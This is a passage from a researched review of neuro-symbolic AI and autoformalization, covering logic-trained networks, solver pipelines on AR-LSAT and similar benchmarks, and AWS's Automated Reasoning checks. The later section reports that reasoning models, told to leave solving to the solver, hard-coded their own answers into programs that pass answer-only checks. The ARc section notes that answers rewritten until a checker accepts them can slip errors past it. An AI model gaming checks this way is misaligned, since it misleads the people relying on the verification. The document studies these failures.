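- Sampling tries a random selection of assignments. It avoids the full count, but the error signal becomes noisy.
- Anytime methods calculate a lower and an upper limit for the probability and narrow the gap until time runs out. The limits are guaranteed, but they may still be far apart.
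- Amortized inference trains a second neural network to predict the result of the calculation. Its answers are fast once it is trained, but they can be wrong on cases unlike those it learned from.
- Local approximations replace one calculation over all the symbols with many small ones, each involving a symbol and its neighbours. They can handle very large problems but may miss how distant parts affect each other.

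An approximation that works for training may be too inexact for checking decisions. To guarantee that its assistant never approves a refund against the rules, an airline would need to check each decision exactly, however the network was trained.

### Do large models make this training unnecessary?

Stein and colleagues argue that large pretrained models largely remove the need to train a network through logical rules. They propose giving such a model instructions and a few examples, having it read the symbols from the input, and passing these to an ordinary program, with no training for the task. Their argument carries some weight because one of them, Mayur Naik, helped create Scallop, a language designed for this kind of training.

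They compared the two approaches on five tasks. The table gives the best result for each.

| Task | Network trained through the program (%) | Pretrained model plus program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 |
| Evaluating handwritten formulas | 96.6 | 71.0 |
| Identifying plants from leaves | 82.3 | 50.9 |
| Answering questions about pictures of objects | 75.0 | 90.0 |
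| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 40.0 | 79.0 |

The trained systems won on three of the five tasks, but Stein and colleagues attribute much of this to memorized quirks of the data. When they added a little visual noise to the images of formulas, the trained system lost 21 points and the pretrained model lost 6. The two lost 11 and 6 points, respectively, on images of leaves. The researchers also asked ten people about leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and the pretrained model had not. In most of their answers, the respondents rejected Scallop's description of the leaf's edge and shape.

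The language comparison is less conclusive than the 39-point gap suggests. Scallop's original CLUTRR system used RoBERTa, which is far smaller than the best pretrained model on this task, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, so the gap may reflect network size more than training method. A fairer test would train the large model through the same rules. Stein and colleagues accept that such fine-tuning will often be preferable to instructions alone, and that training may still be necessary in specialist fields or where only a small model is practical.

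Their argument is also not one against logic. With Gemini 2.0 Flash reading the symbols, the program remained accurate as the CLUTRR questions became more complex, while the same model reasoning in words did worse. (The next section deals with systems that call a solver without training through it.)

Marra and colleagues do not discuss this paper, but they reject two common reasons for abandoning the approach. One is that the logic must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its inputs produce smooth changes in its output from which a training signal can be calculated. Only the network has to be differentiable. In the worked example, any program that can calculate the 96%, by whatever method, can supply it as a target for the network.

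The other objection is that neural-symbolic systems cannot scale. Marra and colleagues reply that the worst-case difficulty of exact calculation is weak evidence about a particular problem or an approximate method. Their strongest example comes from protein design, where local approximations allow training on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. They also point out that symbols need not be independent of each other, and that the independence of the two digits in DeepProbLog's formula is a choice made in that model.

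These replies show that training through rules can be practical, but not that it is worth doing. If a pretrained model already identifies the relevant symbols well, training it through rules adds cost and a risk of shortcuts. This is probably true for an airline, because phrases such as "my flight was cancelled" are common in ordinary text. Training through rules is easier to justify when the input is unfamiliar to pretrained models, outcomes are plentiful and labels for the symbols are scarce. For example, an airline might have years of repair records in its own shorthand, with only the final decision recorded for each aircraft.

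### Its record in language processing

*Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promises in Natural Language Processing?*, a 2022 review by Kyle Hamilton and colleagues, examined earlier research for five promised benefits: reasoning, generalization beyond the training data, interpretability, learning from little data, and transfer to new subjects. Systems that built logic into the network delivered the most benefits. But the studies defined reasoning so differently that their conclusions were hard to compare, and the review predates ChatGPT.

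More recent assessments are cautious. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, favours the approach but writes that most systems have a small neural part and work on one kind of task. One reason is that nobody has built a set of symbols as broad as the subjects an LLM can discuss. The Cyc project has tried since the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand but has never achieved that breadth. Marra and colleagues still describe smaller models, lower data needs and better generalization as hypotheses, with encouraging results in structured settings such as sorting and arithmetic.

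Reasoning shortcuts damage interpretability more than any other promised benefit. Yang gives the example of a customer-service system that exposes the refund amount as a symbol, so the company can check it before paying. An amount in euros is easy to verify, but a symbol such as "cancelled" gives the company the same control only if the network applies it to the same cases as the staff would.

For language, training through logical rules is still experimental and has been tested only on benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from collections such as CLUTRR, whose stories involve at most ten relations and whose rules fit on a few pages. The leading reasoning models now do better on CLUTRR than systems trained this way.

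## Translating text into logic for a solver

The systems in the previous section used rules that a developer had written beforehand, such as the rule of addition. But many questions depend on rules stated in the text, such as the conditions of a logic puzzle or an airline's notice about who may rebook during a strike. With autoformalization, an LLM translates both the facts and the rules of each new problem into a formal language, and a solver does the reasoning. Solvers hardly ever make logical mistakes, so almost all errors in such a pipeline occur in the translation.

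### One puzzle, step by step

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from the left. Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. Suppose the question is which of these must be true: (A) Ann is in chair 1, (B) Bob is in chair 1, or (C) Cy is in chair 2.

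1. The LLM writes a program with three variables, Ann, Bob and Cy. Each is a whole number from 1 to 3, and all three are different.
2. It adds the constraints Ann < Bob and Cy ≠ 1.
3. For each option, the program has the solver look for a seating that obeys the constraints but makes the option false.
4. For option A, Ann would have to be in chair 2 or 3. If she is in chair 2, Bob must be in chair 3 and Cy in chair 1, which breaks a constraint. If she is in chair 3, Bob has no chair to her right. No such seating exists, so A must be true.
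5. For B and C, the solver finds a counterexample: Ann, Bob and Cy in that order. The program prints A.

Many of these pipelines use a solver such as Z3, which rules out whole groups of seatings at once, so it can also handle problems with too many combinations to list.

### Programs that do not run and programs that are wrong

If the LLM names a variable "Ann" and later writes "Anne < Bob", the program stops with an error about an unknown name. The pipeline can then send the error message back to the LLM to repair.

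If the LLM writes "Bob < Ann" instead, the program still runs. The solver correctly works out from this constraint that Bob must be in chair 1, and the user gets the wrong answer, B. Nothing in the pipeline signals a fault, because the constraint is valid and the solver never receives the English text.

Repairs therefore get programs to run without making them right. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, measured this on law-school logic questions, with GPT-4o writing one program per question:

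| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that ran (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 96.5 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 97.4 | 45.7 |
| 3 | 97.8 | 36.5 |

The drop in the last row is almost certainly due to chance. Only six of the 230 questions had programs that still failed after two repairs, so a third repair could affect at most six answers, but the drop is 21 questions. More importantly, nearly every program ran, yet more than half of the answers were still wrong.

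*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan et al., 2025) examines a sample of faulty programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles. In most of the errors in meaning, the model wrote a constraint incorrectly, for example by using a start time as an end time. It left constraints out much less often.

### Law-school questions

AR-LSAT is a collection of logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. Each question describes a situation, such as the order in which several people give talks, and asks which option must, could or cannot be true. The test set has 230 questions.

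Logic-LM, a 2023 system by Liangming Pan and colleagues, translates each question once and repairs the program if the solver reports an error. With GPT-4 it answered 19.6% of the questions correctly. It produced a program that ran for 32.6% of the questions, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer (0.326 × 0.600 = 0.196). Draft-and-Prune, also with GPT-4, reached 78.4%, from a usable program for 91.7% of the questions and a correct answer for 85.5% of those (0.917 × 0.855 = 0.784). It works in three stages:

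- Drafting. The LLM writes 20 plans in ordinary language, each listing the people or things involved, their possible values and how each sentence becomes a constraint. It then writes one program from each plan. The randomness is all in the plans, because random variation in the code itself causes more programs to crash.
- Pruning. The pipeline runs each program and discards it unless exactly one option passes.
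- Voting. The most common answer among the remaining programs wins.

In the seating puzzle, pruning would remove a program that tested what could be true instead of what must be true, because that program would accept both A and C. Pruning would also remove a program that left out the constraint on Cy, because that program would accept no option. It would keep the program with "Bob < Ann", which accepts only B, so only voting can correct that mistake.

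Ni and colleagues also tested the stages separately, which shows where the improvement comes from:

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Logic-LM | 19.6 |
| One program, no draft | 36.4 |
| One program with a draft | 41.8 |
| Twenty programs with drafts, voting only | 45.1 |
| Twenty programs with drafts, pruning and voting | 78.4 |

Their simplest version scored nearly twice as high as Logic-LM, presumably because of better prompts or a more suitable formal language. Drafting and voting added a few points each. Pruning added 33 points, but it needs many programs to choose from. With one program per question, the program survived pruning for 43.3% of questions, and 84.1% of those questions were answered correctly. Using 20 programs per question more than doubled the share of questions with a surviving program, while accuracy on such questions hardly changed.

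(For Logic-LM, "usable" means only that the program ran, while for Draft-and-Prune it also means that the program survived pruning. The 32.6% and the 91.7% therefore measure slightly different things, and the comparison understates how many more of the newer programs run.)

Pruning works so well because it relies on the examiners' guarantee that exactly one option is right. Most questions outside exams have no such guarantee. If a passenger asks which of five flights she may switch to, the right answer might be three of them or none, and pruning would discard the correct program. Pruning made no difference on ProofWriter, where the task is to label a statement true, false or unknown. Accuracy was already 98.3%, and any program without a contradiction gives exactly one of the three labels anyway.

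LINC, a 2023 system by Theo Olausson and colleagues, translates a problem several times and, roughly speaking, votes without pruning. A similar system that Ni and colleagues built with GPT-4o solved every ProofWriter question with ten programs but never scored above 45% on AR-LSAT. ProofWriter's short, regular sentences are much easier to translate than AR-LSAT's exam questions, so high scores on it are weak evidence of how well a system will handle everyday text.

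Draft-and-Prune with GPT-4 failed on 51 questions in the run the team analysed. In 19 cases no program survived pruning, so the system abstained. It answered the other 32 wrongly, half of them because wrong programs outvoted a correct one. An airline could pass the abstentions to staff, but about one in seven of the remaining answers would still be wrong. The method also used about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o, three times as many as voting on 20 answers reasoned out in words, which scored 38%. Ni and colleagues call Draft-and-Prune a research system for controlled settings, and researchers have shown it to work only on benchmarks.

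### What counts as a faithful translation

All these scores count correct answers, and a wrong program can give a correct answer. If the LLM had written that Ann sits immediately to Bob's left, the only possible seating would be Ann, Bob, Cy, and the program would still print A. The mistake would show up only in a question whose answer depends on it.

Checking the translation itself requires a definition of a faithful one. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, show why this is difficult with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". First-order logic, the usual target language, writes "for every" as ∀, "there is" as ∃, "if … then" as → and "and" as ∧. The sentence has at least three reasonable translations:

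| Formula | In words | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | For every student there is an exam that the student passed | Grades |
| ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) | Every student has the property of having passed some exam | Grades, or which exam it was |
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))) | For every student there is an exam in which the student got a sufficient grade | A pass in an exam without grades |

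None of them is wrong, and the best choice depends on what the other sentences are about. If a later sentence mentions grades, only the third will work. An airline would face the same choice in translating "every passenger gets a free bag". A single property, GetsFreeBag, is enough unless someone asks how heavy the bag may be.

Brunello and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a list of symbols, an explanation of each symbol's meaning in ordinary language, and a set of background assumptions, such as that no cube is a tetrahedron. A formula is faithful if, given those meanings and assumptions, it holds exactly when the original text is true. The explanations matter because a solver treats Student(x) and P(x) identically. The name only helps human readers guess the meaning, and semantic alignment depends on whether the LLM uses the symbol for what the explanation describes.

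No program can fully apply this definition. A solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent if they use the same symbols, but the three formulas above do not, and no calculation can compare them with an English sentence. English sentences can also be ambiguous. "Every student passed some exam" can mean that every student passed the same exam, which none of the three formulas expresses. Brunello and colleagues regard checking the meaning of translations as an open problem. Another LLM can judge whether a formula matches the text, but its judgment is not guaranteed to be correct.

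People also have trouble translating text into logic. The annotation guidelines for one widely used dataset accepted a formula meaning "at least one turtle has a shell and can swim" as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". One such turtle would make the formula true, so a solver could not use it to conclude that any other turtle has a shell. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that flawed data and scoring explain why one earlier study put GPT-4's accuracy at about 52% and another at around 80%.

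In their own tests, they gave the models the symbols and their meanings so that a solver could compare each formula with an expert's. With these, chat models such as o3-mini translated single sentences well. This suggests that an airline could sensibly have experts define terms such as "cancelled" and "fare class" once, and leave the LLM only to express each message in those terms.

### Rewording and irrelevant sentences

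A person reasoning in words can ignore an irrelevant sentence, but a translator has to decide whether to formalize it, and every extra formula is another chance for an error. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested this by putting irrelevant sentences in front of short logic problems. It used seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer ones.

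When extra sentences were added to the problems, average accuracy stayed at 73–74% for reasoning in words but fell by 4 to 11 points for the solver pipeline. Facts from Wikipedia did little harm, apparently because the models left them out of their programs. Sentences that looked like part of a logic problem, such as "All dresses are clothes", did the most harm. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with the solver than without it on the original problems (84% against 80%), but less accurate once such sentences were added (73% against 81%).

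Most of the extra failures were programs that did not run, which a pipeline can at least detect. For example, many models tried to translate "True is not false" using symbols that the formal language did not have. As in the law-school tests, error messages helped more programs run but did not consistently improve accuracy.

In a separate test, Hoppe and colleagues inserted a "not" that contradicted common sense and reversed the correct answer, so that a problem might state that all men are immortal. Accuracy fell by 12–13 points both with and without the solver. The programs ran successfully as often as before, so the extra errors came from programs that misstated the problem. The models had evidently translated the common-sense statement instead of the one in the text. An airline whose rules differ from most other airlines' should test specifically for this mistake.

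There is less evidence on rewording, and it is less worrying. *LTLGuard* (2026) translates requirements such as "Every order is eventually shipped" into temporal logic. Even its simplest version usually produced the same formula when a requirement was reworded, though it was less consistent when the sentence kept its structure but its subject changed. The test covered only a few groups of sentences, and a system can be consistent while translating every version wrongly. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) found that rewording mathematical statements made one model's output compile more often and another's less often, but some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

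### When a solver still helps

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found that a solver helps when a problem requires a lot of search and little unstated knowledge. On hard Zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet, GPT-4o scored 8.9% by reasoning in words and 62.1% by writing a program for a solver. On EntailmentBank, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of everyday facts, GPT-4o scored 81.8% in words and 27.4% with a program, because its programs left out the text's unstated assumptions.

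By this standard, a solver would help an airline most with rebooking a school group across several connecting flights with few free seats, and least with deciding whether a guitar counts as hand luggage.

However, GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and stronger models need less help. On AR-LSAT, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 83.0% when it reasoned in words to 93.8% with Draft-and-Prune. Part of that gain may come from having more attempts, since the pipeline wrote ten programs while R1 alone gave one answer. In a fairer comparison using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, Ni and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts, and the pipeline still did better.

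Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% when reasoning in words and 95.4% with the pipeline. We can learn little about solvers from this result because the test is faulty. Ni and colleagues found eight questions with a wrong official answer and one that did not match its text, so a perfect system would score only about 96%. Kimi had reached that limit without a solver, so finding out whether it would benefit from one would require harder problems.

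In a 2025 study, Amonkar and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on harder problems. Each model planned meetings and trips and solved Zebra puzzles, once by reasoning in words and once by writing a program. Writing a program gave worse results in 15 or 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task (the paper gives both numbers).

They did not cope much better with large problems either. In 10 of 12 combinations, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest. A solver may handle the search easily, but the LLM still has to translate every constraint. Small error rates add up, as they did in the family stories. If errors were independent and the LLM translated each constraint with 98% accuracy, it would translate only 45% of problems with 40 constraints perfectly. Newer models also do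 worse on larger problems. In the 2026 study by Amonkar and colleagues, which included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, programs for meeting planning were correct for 70% of the smallest third of problems and 51% of the largest third.

Reasoning in words also has limits. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that all the models tested wrote fewer correct proofs as problems got larger. The decline was very gentle for Gemini 3.1 and fairly gentle for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the other models failed on most of the larger problems.

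Sudoku tests search largely apart from translation, because a grid of digits needs almost no translating into logic. An ordinary solver can complete any standard Sudoku in well under a second, and it never rules out a digit that belongs in the solution. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network with only 800,000 parameters to rule out digits step by step, as a solver does. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 hard puzzles. In 1.27 million attempts, it gave four wrong answers and was otherwise right or abstained. A network can therefore come very close to a solver on one kind of search, but this one had to be trained for Sudoku, and its test results don't guarantee correct answers on other puzzles.

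When a reasoning model can also solve a problem in words, the best argument for using a solver is that it reduces computation. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports that the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 were almost perfect on the hardest problems in PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic questions, but that much smaller models using the solver Z3 did about as well with a fraction of the computation.

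Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an ordinary Apple computer. On 120 ordering problems, translating each problem into logic once and running a solver gave 98.3% correct answers, compared with 70.0% for a vote among five answers reasoned in words. On a harder set, the figures were 93.3% and 28.3%. The advantage did not extend to every model or task, and the solver only added work where the small model could already answer in one short step.

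### Solving the problem before translating it

A solver's guarantee depends on the solver doing the reasoning, but reasoning models often do it themselves first. Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 translations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.8 27B, using another LLM to label the written reasoning. Although the models were instructed to leave the solving to the program, they tried out values in 85% of cases and usually reached a complete answer before writing any code.

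Most of this effort was redundant, because the program then worked out the answer again. But 9% of the programs that ran included at least part of the model's own solution, and 47 of them only printed an answer. In the seating puzzle, such a program would just print "A". Whenever the model's reasoning was right, it would pass any test that checks only answers. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed an answer was correct, compared with 32% of those that searched for one.

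Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1 worked much better. The researchers supplied the real values only when the program ran. The models then spent 97% fewer tokens on solving, and accuracy did not fall. This was tested only on calendar and meeting problems, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the text. It might also suit refund calculations, since the fare and the departure date can be filled in later. The program could then no longer print an amount that the model had calculated in advance, but the amount would still be wrong if the model misread the refund rule.

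## A commercial checker for policy answers

The pipelines in the previous section translate each problem's facts and rules from scratch, so nobody can correct the rules before the solver uses them. But an airline's refund rules, for example, are the same for every passenger, so the airline could have them translated once and checked by its staff. The LLM would then translate only each question and answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system that works this way, called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy.

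AWS released a preview of ARc in December 2024 and made it generally available in August 2025. Most of what outsiders know about ARc's performance comes from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2026 conference paper by An, Bayless and colleagues. All but one of its 30 authors work for AWS.

### Building the policy model

The paper's example is a park with these prices:

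- Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of the admission fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough money. This looks right at first, because the low-season price is $37.50, the discount lowers it to $22.50, and the processing fee and tax raise it to $35.75.

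Credits make the visit cheaper, even though they reduce her discount. With 25% off and the processing fee, admission is about $38.13. She can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. When An and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, both accepted it on the assumption that a smaller discount would make credits a bad deal.

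ARc's first stage turns the price list into a policy model, a set of formal rules and variables:

1. A program splits the document into passages. For each passage, an LLM writes rules and variables, and describes each variable in ordinary language. The low-season price becomes "if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee".
2. If a rule is malformed, the LLM gets the error message and repairs it.
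3. The program combines the rules from all the passages. It merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and renames those that share a name but not a meaning.
4. People who know the policy vet the result. This step is optional.

Several tools help reviewers vet the rules. One looks for unused variables and contradictory rules. Another displays each rule as an if–then sentence, using a fixed template rather than an LLM, so the sentence always matches the formula. Reviewers can also write test questions or have the solver generate situations that the rules allow. If a generated situation should not be possible, the rules must be wrong, because that test involves no LLM translation. A written question that fails is harder to diagnose, since the fault could be in the rules or in the translation of the question.

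Vetting the rules is manageable for a page of park prices, but a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which few companies would check line by line.

### Translating and testing an answer

In the second stage, an LLM translates the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. Here the premises are that the visitor is a senior with $35.40 and that it is the low season, and the conclusion is that she cannot enter. The solver then looks for situations that fit the rules and premises. It finds one in which the conclusion is false (she buys 15 credits) and one in which it is true (she buys none), so ARc doesn't approve the answer and shows both situations to explain why.

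It would not approve "Yes, $35.40 is enough" either, because that also depends on the credits, which the answer would have to mention. ARc rejects many correct answers, and this strictness probably explains some of those rejections.

The checker can return seven verdicts, and only the first is an approval. The examples assume an airline that refunds passengers if their flight leaves at least five hours late and they do not travel on it.

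| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | "Your flight left six hours late and you didn't take it, so you can get a refund" |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | The same facts, followed by "so you can't get a refund" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "Your flight left six hours late, so you can get a refund" (she may have taken it) |
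| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | One rule grants this passenger a refund and another refuses it |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The LLMs' translations differ too much | "You'll get it back", where "it" could be the fare or the bag fee |
| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables for the text | An answer about the in-flight film |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer that goes through dozens of fares |

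ARc has three LLMs translate the same text separately to catch mistranslations, which An and colleagues call redundant translation. The solver checks how many of the three translations support each claim. If the visitor is refused entry in two translations and admitted in one, the first claim gets a confidence score of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. By default, ARc requires a score of 3/3.

Because all three LLMs use the policy model's variables, the solver can check whether two differently written translations mean the same thing. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a related check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. It turns a formula back into English, formalizes that English again and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Neither method catches a misreading that recurs in every translation, and different LLMs often make the same mistakes, as discussed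 in the later section on failure rates.

### What 99.4% soundness means

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 policy documents whose answers often depend on conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that ARc should not approve. They made most of the added answers by reversing a correct answer or deleting a condition it needed, and 14 belonged to questions that the documents do not answer. They ran all 563 examples three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

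| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

An and colleagues' headline figure is 99.4% "soundness", by which they mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This is weaker than soundness in logic, where a sound system never proves anything false. The next table compares the figure with two standard measures and shows what two useless checkers would score on the same test.

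| Measure | Calculation | ARc (%) | Approves nothing (%) | Approves everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions | 99.4 | 100 | 67.0 |
| Precision | Correct approvals / all approvals | 94.4 | Undefined | 67.0 |
| Recall | Correct approvals / all correct answers | 14.9 | 0 | 100 |

About one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong, and it approved only about one in seven correct answers. Its soundness looks so high mainly because it approved only 179 of the 1,689 answers, and the measure counts every answer it turns down in its favour.

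An and colleagues chose the measure after hearing from customers that run chatbots. These companies handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. The researchers acknowledge that soundness rewards a checker for declining to approve, so they also report recall.

This measure is sensible for a manager who has to estimate the total number of wrong approvals. It is less useful to an employee who wants to know whether to trust an approved answer, which is a question about precision. Yet the paper's introduction describes staff relying on an answer because ARc has approved it. The first version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) described soundness as "the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid", which is the definition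 of precision, although the formula beside it was the one for soundness. In that version, soundness was 99.2% and precision was 92.6%.

Soundness and precision also depend on how often the chatbot is right. If 99% of an airline's answers were correct, a checker that approved everything would reach Amazon's 99% target for soundness. The test may understate ARc's precision, because a third of the test answers were wrong. If an airline's chatbot were right 90% of the time and ARc made errors at the same rates as in the test, then out of 1,000 answers it would approve about 134 correct ones and two wrong ones, for a precision of nearly 99%. Those error rates might not hold, because An and colleagues generated most of the wrong answers mechanically, and they accept that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

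The advertising is harder to defend. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". On this test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense (the share of all decisions that were right) was 42.4%. The 99% presumably refers to soundness. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) stated that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true of the solver but not of the LLMs that translate for it.

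### LLM judges and LINC

An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same examples, including LLM judges that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An LLM judge reads the policy, the question and the answer, and gives a verdict without using formal logic.

| Checker | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
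| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 16.9 |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| Three LLM judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 55.0 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 |

Only ARc and LINC, the 2023 system that translates a problem several times and votes, reached the 99% target. LINC had better soundness and precision. An and colleagues prefer ARc because it approved more than twice as many correct answers and because LINC could not formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases, while ARc had only five such errors. The error counts may overstate ARc's advantage, since ARc returns a regular verdict rather than an error for text it cannot translate.

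The judge with extended reasoning had almost the same precision as ARc and approved nearly four times as many correct answers. Suppose the airline used this judge and randomly discarded 73% of its approvals. That would leave about 168 correct approvals and 13 wrong ones, a soundness of 99.2% and a recall of 14.8%. This absurd procedure would meet Amazon's target and nearly match ARc. On this test, most of ARc's lead in soundness over the best judge comes from approving fewer answers, and the difference between ARc's 10 wrong approvals and the judge's 13 is too small to mean much.

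Redundant translation does better than discarding approvals at random. Requiring three translations to agree removed 63% of the wrong approvals (17) and 47% of the correct ones (148).

Another advantage of ARc, which the table doesn't measure, is that an outsider can check the proof behind each approval with a different program. ARc lists the rules and translated premises that justify the verdict. A judge's written explanation may sound as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right, as happened with the two Claude models in the park example.

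### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The main test used short, self-contained policies. To find out how much vetting helps with a real one, An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy and wrote 62 tests, 44 with correct answers and 18 without.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness (%) | 96.8 | 100 |
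| Precision (%) | 84.6 | 100 |
| Recall (%) | 25.0 | 45.5 |

One fault the reviewers found concerned passengers who were denied boarding. Early in the document, the policy rules out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later part lists exceptions. The LLM translated both parts without connecting them, so these passengers were ineligible for a refund under one rule and eligible under another. When a chatbot correctly answered that such a passenger was eligible, ARc returned "Impossible" and listed the two rules, so the reviewers could see what to repair.

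The contradiction made this fault easy to find. If the LLM had left out the exception, ARc would have approved the wrong answer, that the passenger gets nothing, with a valid proof from an incomplete set of rules.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. The airline has to decide, because no translator can settle that. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*, Cook, an Amazon vice president and a co-author of the paper, says two of the field's biggest challenges are accurate autoformalization and getting people to agree on what rules mean.

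The gain in recall is encouraging, but the 100% is weak evidence because there were only 18 chances for a wrong approval. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new to them. The work took several hours for a single policy, and the airline would have to repeat part of it whenever the policy changed.

### Revising answers until they pass

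When an answer fails, an LLM can use ARc's feedback to rewrite and resubmit it, instead of the answer going straight to staff. In the park example, the feedback would show that entry depends on credits, and the LLM could add that condition. On human-vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%.

Revision worked best on answers that were incomplete or plainly wrong. Within five rounds, 69% of Satisfiable answers and 83% of Invalid ones became Valid, compared with 25% of ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. Rewriting ambiguous and Impossible answers is usually not enough, because the policy model itself needs to change.

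The 46% is based on ARc's own verdicts, so it does not establish that the revised answers were correct. Rewriting an answer until a checker accepts it can also produce errors that the checker misses. In a separate experiment on 522 ConditionalQA examples, ten rounds of revision raised ARc's approvals from 55 to 123. By the paper's figures, a panel of three LLM judges would have rejected about 50 of those 123. This gives only a rough idea of the risk, because such panels also reject most correct answers.

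The 14 questions that the documents did not answer are a better test, because no revised answer to them should pass. ARc eventually approved an answer to one of them. When the panel of three judges provided the feedback and the verdicts, the panel approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14. ARc therefore seems much less likely than an LLM judge to approve a bad answer after repeated revisions, which is a stronger argument for it than the soundness score.

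### Delays, limits and outside tests

A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and each round of revision adds another. ARc needs the complete answer before it can start, so the chatbot cannot display its reply word by word. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product's documentation, lists further limits:

- ARc reports its verdict but blocks nothing. The customer's own software has to decide what to do with the answer.
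- It works only in US English, so an airline could not use it directly on answers in Hindi or Yorùbá.
- It does not detect attempts to manipulate the chatbot through text hidden in its input.
- It ignores anything the policy model has no variable for. AWS's example is a student who may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict could be Valid.

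Airline policies tend to contain many numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions, all of which An and colleagues say are hard to translate without human help.

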